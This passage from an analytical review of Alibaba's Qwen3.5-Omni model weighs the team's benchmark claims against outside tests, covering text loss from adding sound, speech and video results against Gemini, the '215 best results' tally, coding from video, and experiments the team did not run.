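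These results suggest that stage two could transfer safety behavior that depends only on the words of a request. A typed request for help with a crime and a spoken one contain the same words, so the same refusal suits both. But if a child asks aloud how much of a medicine to take, the typed version gives no hint of the speaker's age, so the answer to it would be the wrong target for the recording.

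*DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of safety in multi-turn everyday conversations, cites Qwen3.5-Omni's technical report and is the first place to look for outside results on the model. Alibaba has been more open about its other line of voice models. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* reports tests with multi-turn attacks in Chinese and English, and a study of 50 sessions in which people tried to make the model misbehave. Alibaba also trains that model to refuse requests that a company's policy forbids, and checks that the model has left the company's database unchanged when it refuses.

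## What tests of understanding show about the design

According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, the model handles text and images "without degradation" compared with Qwen models of the same size. If so, a customer who needs sound can choose it over a model without sound and get equally good results on text and images. The evidence is a comparison of Omni-Plus with Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct, which accepts text, images and video but not sound.

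### What adding sound costs

The table shows some of the team's results, including the largest loss and the largest gain.

| Test | Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct | Omni-Plus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 67.4 | 66.4 | −1.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 85.9 | 83.9 | −2.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 67.1 | 65.6 | −1.5 |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 68.3 | 65.5 | −2.8 |
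| BFCL-V4 (calling other software) | 66.1 | 63.3 | −2.8 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 62.0 | 57.0 | −5.0 |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 60.2 | 59.6 | −0.6 |
| MMLongBench-Doc (long documents with images) | 59.7 | 57.5 | −2.2 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday photos) | 79.1 | 84.1 | +5.0 |
| MVBench (short videos) | 76.7 | 79.0 | +2.3 |
| LVBench (long videos) | 68.6 | 71.2 | +2.6 |
| MME-VideoOCR (reading text in videos) | 74.2 | 77.0 | +2.8 |

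Omni-Plus scored lower on 12 of the 14 text tests, the same on one and higher on one. The average loss was 1.4 points, and the loss reached 3 points only on AA-LCR. If the two models were equally good and chance decided each result, Omni-Plus would score lower on at least 12 of the 13 untied tests only about once in 600 tries. The team's description of the models as "on par" in text is reasonable for most uses, but "without degradation" is too strong.

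Omni-Plus scored lower on 15 of the 24 image tests, higher on eight and the same on one, but its gains were larger than its losses, so the average difference is almost exactly zero. It scored higher on all six video tests, by 1.8 points on average.

The text losses may come from the training that followed the start from Qwen3.5, rather than from sound itself. The model trained mostly on material other than text and then went through its own post-training, and either could weaken its text skills slightly. The drop on AA-LCR might come more specifically from the long-context stage, which raised the share of long audio and video and may have reduced the share of long documents. The loss on MMLongBench-Doc, the largest among the image tests, fits this explanation, but the small loss on LongBench v2 does not.

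The team credits the video gains to training on video and audio together. Access to the soundtrack during testing probably does not explain them, because the team lists these as vision tests and reports a separate Video-MME score with sound (83.7, compared with 81.9 without). But the team also added written timestamps and included silent video in the extra training, and more training on video of any kind might have produced the same gains.

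*Qwen3.8-Omni*, the paper on the successor model, provides a second case by comparing Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash with Qwen3.8-Flash, its counterpart without sound. The omni model scored higher on six of nine text tests and at most 0.9 points lower on the other three, so a model can evidently learn to process sound without getting worse at text overall. However, its advantage on LVBench was only 0.3 points.

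The mix of training data may explain part of the change. Text made up about 42% of the tokens in the successor's general pretraining stage, twice the share in Qwen3.5-Omni's, while audio fell from 46% to 27%. The successor was also worse at transcribing speech in 60 languages, with an error rate of 9.3% against 7.2% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. These results suggest a trade-off between text and audio in the training data, although the team also changed the language model and the post-training.

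All of this evidence concerns Plus. The team did not publish scores for a version of Flash without sound, and a smaller model might lose more because it has fewer parameters to share among text, images and sound.

### Sound and video compared with Gemini

For sound, the team's main rival is Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's leading model at the time.

| Test | Omni-Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| MMAU (speech, music and other sounds) | 82.2 | 81.1 |
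| MMAR (harder reasoning about sound) | 80.0 | 83.7 |
| RUL-MuchoMusic (questions about music) | 72.4 | 59.6 |
| VoiceBench (spoken requests) | 93.1 | 88.9 |
| WildSpeech-Bench (spoken requests) | 75.4 | 76.3 |
| FLEURS translation (higher is better) | 32.8 | 32.1 |
| FLEURS recognition, 60 languages (% errors) | 6.55 | 7.32 |
| LibriSpeech, clean part (% errors) | 1.11 | 3.36 |
| KeSpeech, Chinese dialects (% errors) | 3.46 | 23.67 |

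Omni-Plus is clearly ahead of Gemini in speech recognition and music. It made fewer errors on all eight recognition benchmarks, though five are in Chinese. On FLEURS, Gemini had a lower error rate in English (2.7% against 3.2%) and a much lower one in Hindi (4.5% against 9.7%). The team describes the two models' results on MMAR as "comparable", although Gemini leads by 3.7 points.

The results are more even when a test combines sound and pictures:

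| Test | Omni-Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DailyOmni (everyday videos) | 84.6 | 82.7 |
| Qualcomm IVD (spoken questions about live scenes) | 68.5 | 66.2 |
| Omni-Cloze (detailed descriptions) | 64.8 | 57.2 |
| AVUT (understanding videos with sound) | 85.0 | 85.6 |
| WorldSense (real-world videos) | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| AV-SpeakerBench (speakers in videos) | 71.3 | 75.1 |
| Video-MME with sound | 83.7 | 89.0 |
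| OmniGAIA (tasks that need tools) | 57.2 | 68.9 |

Omni-Plus leads Gemini on three of the eight tests. Without OmniGAIA, the two models' averages are 74.4 and 74.5, which supports the team's claim that its model has reached Gemini's level in audio-visual understanding. Omni-Plus trails by 11.7 points on OmniGAIA, which requires a model to find information on the web as well as understand a recording. Omni-Flash scored only 33.9 on OmniGAIA, although it was within 3 points of Omni-Plus on DailyOmni. Tool use therefore seems to depend much more on the strength of the language model than answering ordinary questions about a video does.

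#### Knowing who is speaking

The April tables omit a serious weakness in tracking who says what in a meeting. *Qwen3.8-Omni* reports a test of Omni-Plus on AliMeeting, a set of recorded Chinese meetings, in which a model has to mark who speaks when and transcribe each person's words. Omni-Plus had a diarization error rate of 88.1%, which is the share of speaking time that it missed or assigned wrongly. Its word error rate was 89.6% when words had to be credited to the right speaker.

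Yet Omni-Plus had an error rate of only 4.8% on the meeting part of WenetSpeech, which tests transcription without speaker labels. It can evidently recognize the words of a meeting but cannot reliably produce a transcript with the speakers marked. On AISHELL-4, another set of meetings, both error rates were exactly 100%, which suggests that its answers often did not fit the required format.

Training is a more likely cause of the older model's failure than its long audio tokens, which can blur a quick change of speaker. The successor's tokens are just as long, but its error rates on AliMeeting were 3.4% and 17.2%. It has an additional encoder for the direction of sounds, which may help with some recordings, but its results show that long tokens don't prevent a model from telling speakers apart.

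The April report also has no separate test of long audio, despite the claim that the model handles more than ten hours. Later results are mixed. In a test of long recordings in several languages, Omni-Plus had the lowest word error rate of five systems, at 6.89%. On LongAudioSpan, which requires reasoning about long recordings, it answered 74.4% of questions correctly, compared with 79.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 82.7% for the successor.

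### What the 215 best results are

The Qwen Team says that Omni-Plus achieves state-of-the-art results on 215 "subtasks and benchmarks". The Decoder gives the breakdown:

| Kind of result | Number |
|---|---|
| Audio-visual benchmarks | 3 |
| Audio benchmarks | 5 |
| Speech recognition benchmarks | 8 |
| Translation results for single languages | 156 |
| Recognition results for single languages | 43 |

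Only 16 of the 215 results are whole benchmarks, and the other 199 all come from FLEURS. The average over 60 FLEURS languages is presumably also one of the eight recognition benchmarks, which would bring the FLEURS total to 200.

The translation tables cover 58 languages in each of four directions (from English, from Chinese, into English and into Chinese), for a total of 232 results. Omni-Plus won 156 of them, or about two-thirds. Its average advantage over Gemini 3.1 Pro was small, at 0.7 points on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference. The main exception was translation from Cantonese into Chinese, where Omni-Plus scored 36.8 and Gemini 21.2.

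In speech recognition, Omni-Plus beats or ties Gemini 3.1 Pro in 43 of 60 languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Transcribe, included in the same table, does better than Omni-Plus in Chinese and Urdu, which leaves Omni-Plus with the best or joint best result in 41. That is still impressive, but the number 215 is weak evidence of how well the model understands sound and video in general.

### Writing code from a video

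The team uses the name "audio-visual vibe coding" for writing programs from spoken and filmed instructions. A user might film a sketch of a web page, point at a box and say, "Put the menu here." The team calls this ability emergent, meaning it appeared as training grew, though no one trained the model for it directly.

Writing code from a video may be less surprising than that description suggests, because it combines skills Omni-Plus had already learned. The model writes code from typed requests, scoring 65.6 on LiveCodeBench, and one of its teacher models specialized in coding. It had also learned to understand speech and video.

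Part of the training may have been even closer to the task. In the second stage of post-training, the model learned to answer spoken questions as it had answered typed ones. The team does not say whether any of these were requests for programs, but if some were, the model practiced writing code from speech. Pretraining might also have included programming tutorials, in which a speaker explains code as it appears on the screen.

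The April report has no score for this ability, only the claim and demonstrations. The team could have tested smaller models or earlier checkpoints on the same tasks to show that the ability emerged with scale. It could also have given Qwen3.5-Plus a written description of each video to find out whether the omni model does more than combine two existing skills.

*Omni2Web* (2026), a benchmark in which models develop websites from audio-visual instructions, comes closest to providing a score. In one track, the model edits the website itself. In another, it writes down what the user wants, and a fixed second program makes the changes. The table combines the benchmark's results with the first score for Omni-Plus, which comes from *Qwen3.8-Omni*.

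| How the website was edited | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| By the model itself | 29.6 | 51.2 |
| By the second program, from the model's written instructions | 51.1 | 49.8 |

With correct instructions, the second program scores 89.7. Omni-Plus therefore misses much of what the user wants, but on this measure it understands the instructions slightly better than every other model in the test, including Gemini. When Omni-Plus has to make the changes itself, its score drops by more than 21 points, while Gemini's hardly changes. It is weaker than Gemini mainly at carrying out the work, even though coding is the part of the task it was taught in text.

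### Tests by other researchers

None of the team's tables of understanding results includes Qwen3-Omni, so outside tests are the best evidence of how much Qwen3.5-Omni improves on it. Those tests are less favorable to the new model than the team's comparison with Gemini.

Sun, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested Omni-Plus as a video assistant in *OmniAssistBench*. They turned internet videos into conversations with a user who has a goal, such as making a latte, and filmed three longer cases themselves. The benchmark has 300 videos and 685 questions, most of them spoken in the video. Each model replied in text, and GPT-5 graded the replies. A score of 60 means the reply is at least partly useful, and 40 means the model understood the request but answered incorrectly.

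Omni-Plus scored 51.6 overall, against 51.2 for its predecessor, Qwen3-Omni, though Omni-Plus is probably about 13 times as large. It did worse than Qwen3-Omni on basic perception, such as noticing small details (41.6 against 46.4), and was especially poor at following hand gestures and written notes. It did better on tasks that involve a user's goal (57.8 against 53.8). It was the best of all 11 models at waiting for an event before responding, scoring 61.0 against 58.6 for Gemini 3 Pro.

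On the three filmed cases, Qwen3.5-Omni scored 50.6 and Qwen3-Omni scored 53.8. The cases last 17 minutes on average, so Qwen3.5-Omni's longer context should have helped, but it produced no obvious gain. With only 47 questions, the difference in scores could easily be chance.

Researchers from Renmin University and Tencent tested Flash, again with text replies, in *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* They generated 1,000 videos in which people speak to an assistant or to each other. The tested model must either give suitable help or output a marker for silence. A language model then checks separately whether each reply is in the right language, addresses the right request and fits the scene.

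Flash did no better overall than Qwen3-Omni, and it had particular trouble telling a request to the assistant from a conversation between other people. It scored 13.5 on that task, while a model that always stayed silent would have scored 50. This is a poor result for a model advertised as able to recognize when a user wants to speak. However, the test used complete videos rather than a live call, so it did not cover the separate turn detector that Alibaba Cloud offers.

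Gemini 3.7 Flash leads with 59.6, but the comparison is not quite equal because Gemini reasons at length before it answers and Qwen3.5-Omni has no such mode. Qwen3-Omni had both thinking and direct versions, and the thinking version scored 9.1 points higher, so a thinking version of Qwen3.5-Omni might well have narrowed the gap.

Flash did much better on science questions. *S3-Bench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,980 spoken questions from ten fields, full of technical terms, abbreviations and formulas. Most of the team works at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and some members work at Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba. The team scored the text of the answers for correctness and separately scored how well the speech matched that text.

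Flash answered 63.6% of the questions correctly, the best result in the test and about 10 points above Qwen3-Omni. The researchers also tested a chain of separate programs, with Whisper for speech recognition, Qwen3-8B for the answer and Qwen3-TTS for speech, which scored 60.4%. When asked to transcribe the questions, Flash got 33.9% of the technical terms wrong and Whisper 44.4%, so better speech recognition may account for part of Flash's advantage over the chain. But the chain used an older and fairly small language model, and a stronger one might have closed the gap. Flash's speech differed from its text by 3.7% of words, compared with 50.2% for Qwen3-Omni.

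A fourth test is not independent, because several of its creators work at Alibaba. In *OmniVChat*, He, Chu and colleagues (2026) generated 2,800 video calls and graded the models' text replies against a list of criteria for each call. Omni-Plus scored 53.3%, ahead of Qwen3-Omni but behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 60.7%. It trailed Gemini most in noticing that an object is absent or that a user's claim contradicts the picture, scoring 36.1% to Gemini's 63.7%.

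| Test | Version | Qwen3.5-Omni | Qwen3-Omni | Best released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Plus | 51.6 | 51.2 | 66.4 |
| *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* | Flash | 34.2 | 35.7 | 59.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | Flash | 63.6 | 53.2 | 63.6 |
| He and colleagues | Plus | 53.3 | 46.5 | 66.7 |

All the scores in the table are for text replies, so they measure the Thinker, not the Talker. The new generation is clearly better at science questions and somewhat better in the generated video calls, but its scores on the other two tests are almost unchanged. Knowledge and speech recognition seem to have improved more than the ability to work out what a person in front of the camera needs.

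### Why the scores do not isolate the design

Between Qwen3-Omni and Qwen3.5-Omni, the team changed the attention layers, the length of the audio tokens, the timestamps, the amount and mix of training data, and the post-training. Plus is far larger than its predecessor. Any of these differences could explain a higher score, and a score could stay the same because a gain from one offset a loss from another. Comparing Flash with Qwen3-Omni probably removes most of the size difference, but the other differences remain.

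He and colleagues raised Qwen3-Omni's score on their test from 46.5% to 65.2% by fine-tuning it on up to 5,600 generated conversations, without changing its design. That gain of 18.7 points is almost three times the difference between Qwen3-Omni and Omni-Plus. The training conversations came from the same generator as the test, which should make them unusually helpful. But the score also rose on 360 conversations that people had recorded, from 40.2% to 63.2%. Omni-Plus, which is larger and has the newer design, scored 48.2% on those.

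To measure the effect of a design choice, the team would have to train two models that differ only in that choice. The table lists the comparisons that would test the team's main claims.

| Question | Experiment needed | Closest published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does sound weaken text skills? | Continue training Qwen3.5 on the same text, with and without sound | Omni-Plus against Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct |
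| Does sound improve video understanding? | Train on the same videos, with and without their soundtracks | The same two models |
| Does hybrid attention lose details in long recordings? | Train a Thinker with full attention in every layer on the same data | A comparison of smaller models on text |
| Do longer audio tokens lose information? | Train with 80- and 160-millisecond tokens | None |
| Do written timestamps help? | Train with and without them | None |
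| Does ARIA make speech more reliable? | Train the same Talker with ARIA and with parallel tracks | None |

The Qwen Team may have run some of these experiments privately, since it had to choose between the options. Running them at full size would be expensive, but researchers could answer most of the questions with smaller models, as the team did for text when it compared attention layers.

Outsiders can change only what they send to Alibaba's servers. For example, *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* replaced the sound with a written transcript, and 21 of the 30 model configurations it tested did better. Such a test can show whether a model makes good use of sound, but not which component is responsible when it fails. With the weights, researchers could remove the timestamps, shorten AuT's attention window or fine-tune the model as He and colleagues did with its predecessor.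 They still could not repeat the pretraining without the data. The most practical substitute is to attach Qwen3-Omni's open audio encoder to an open Qwen3.5 model and run the comparisons on the combined model, though the results might not hold for a model as large as Omni-Plus.
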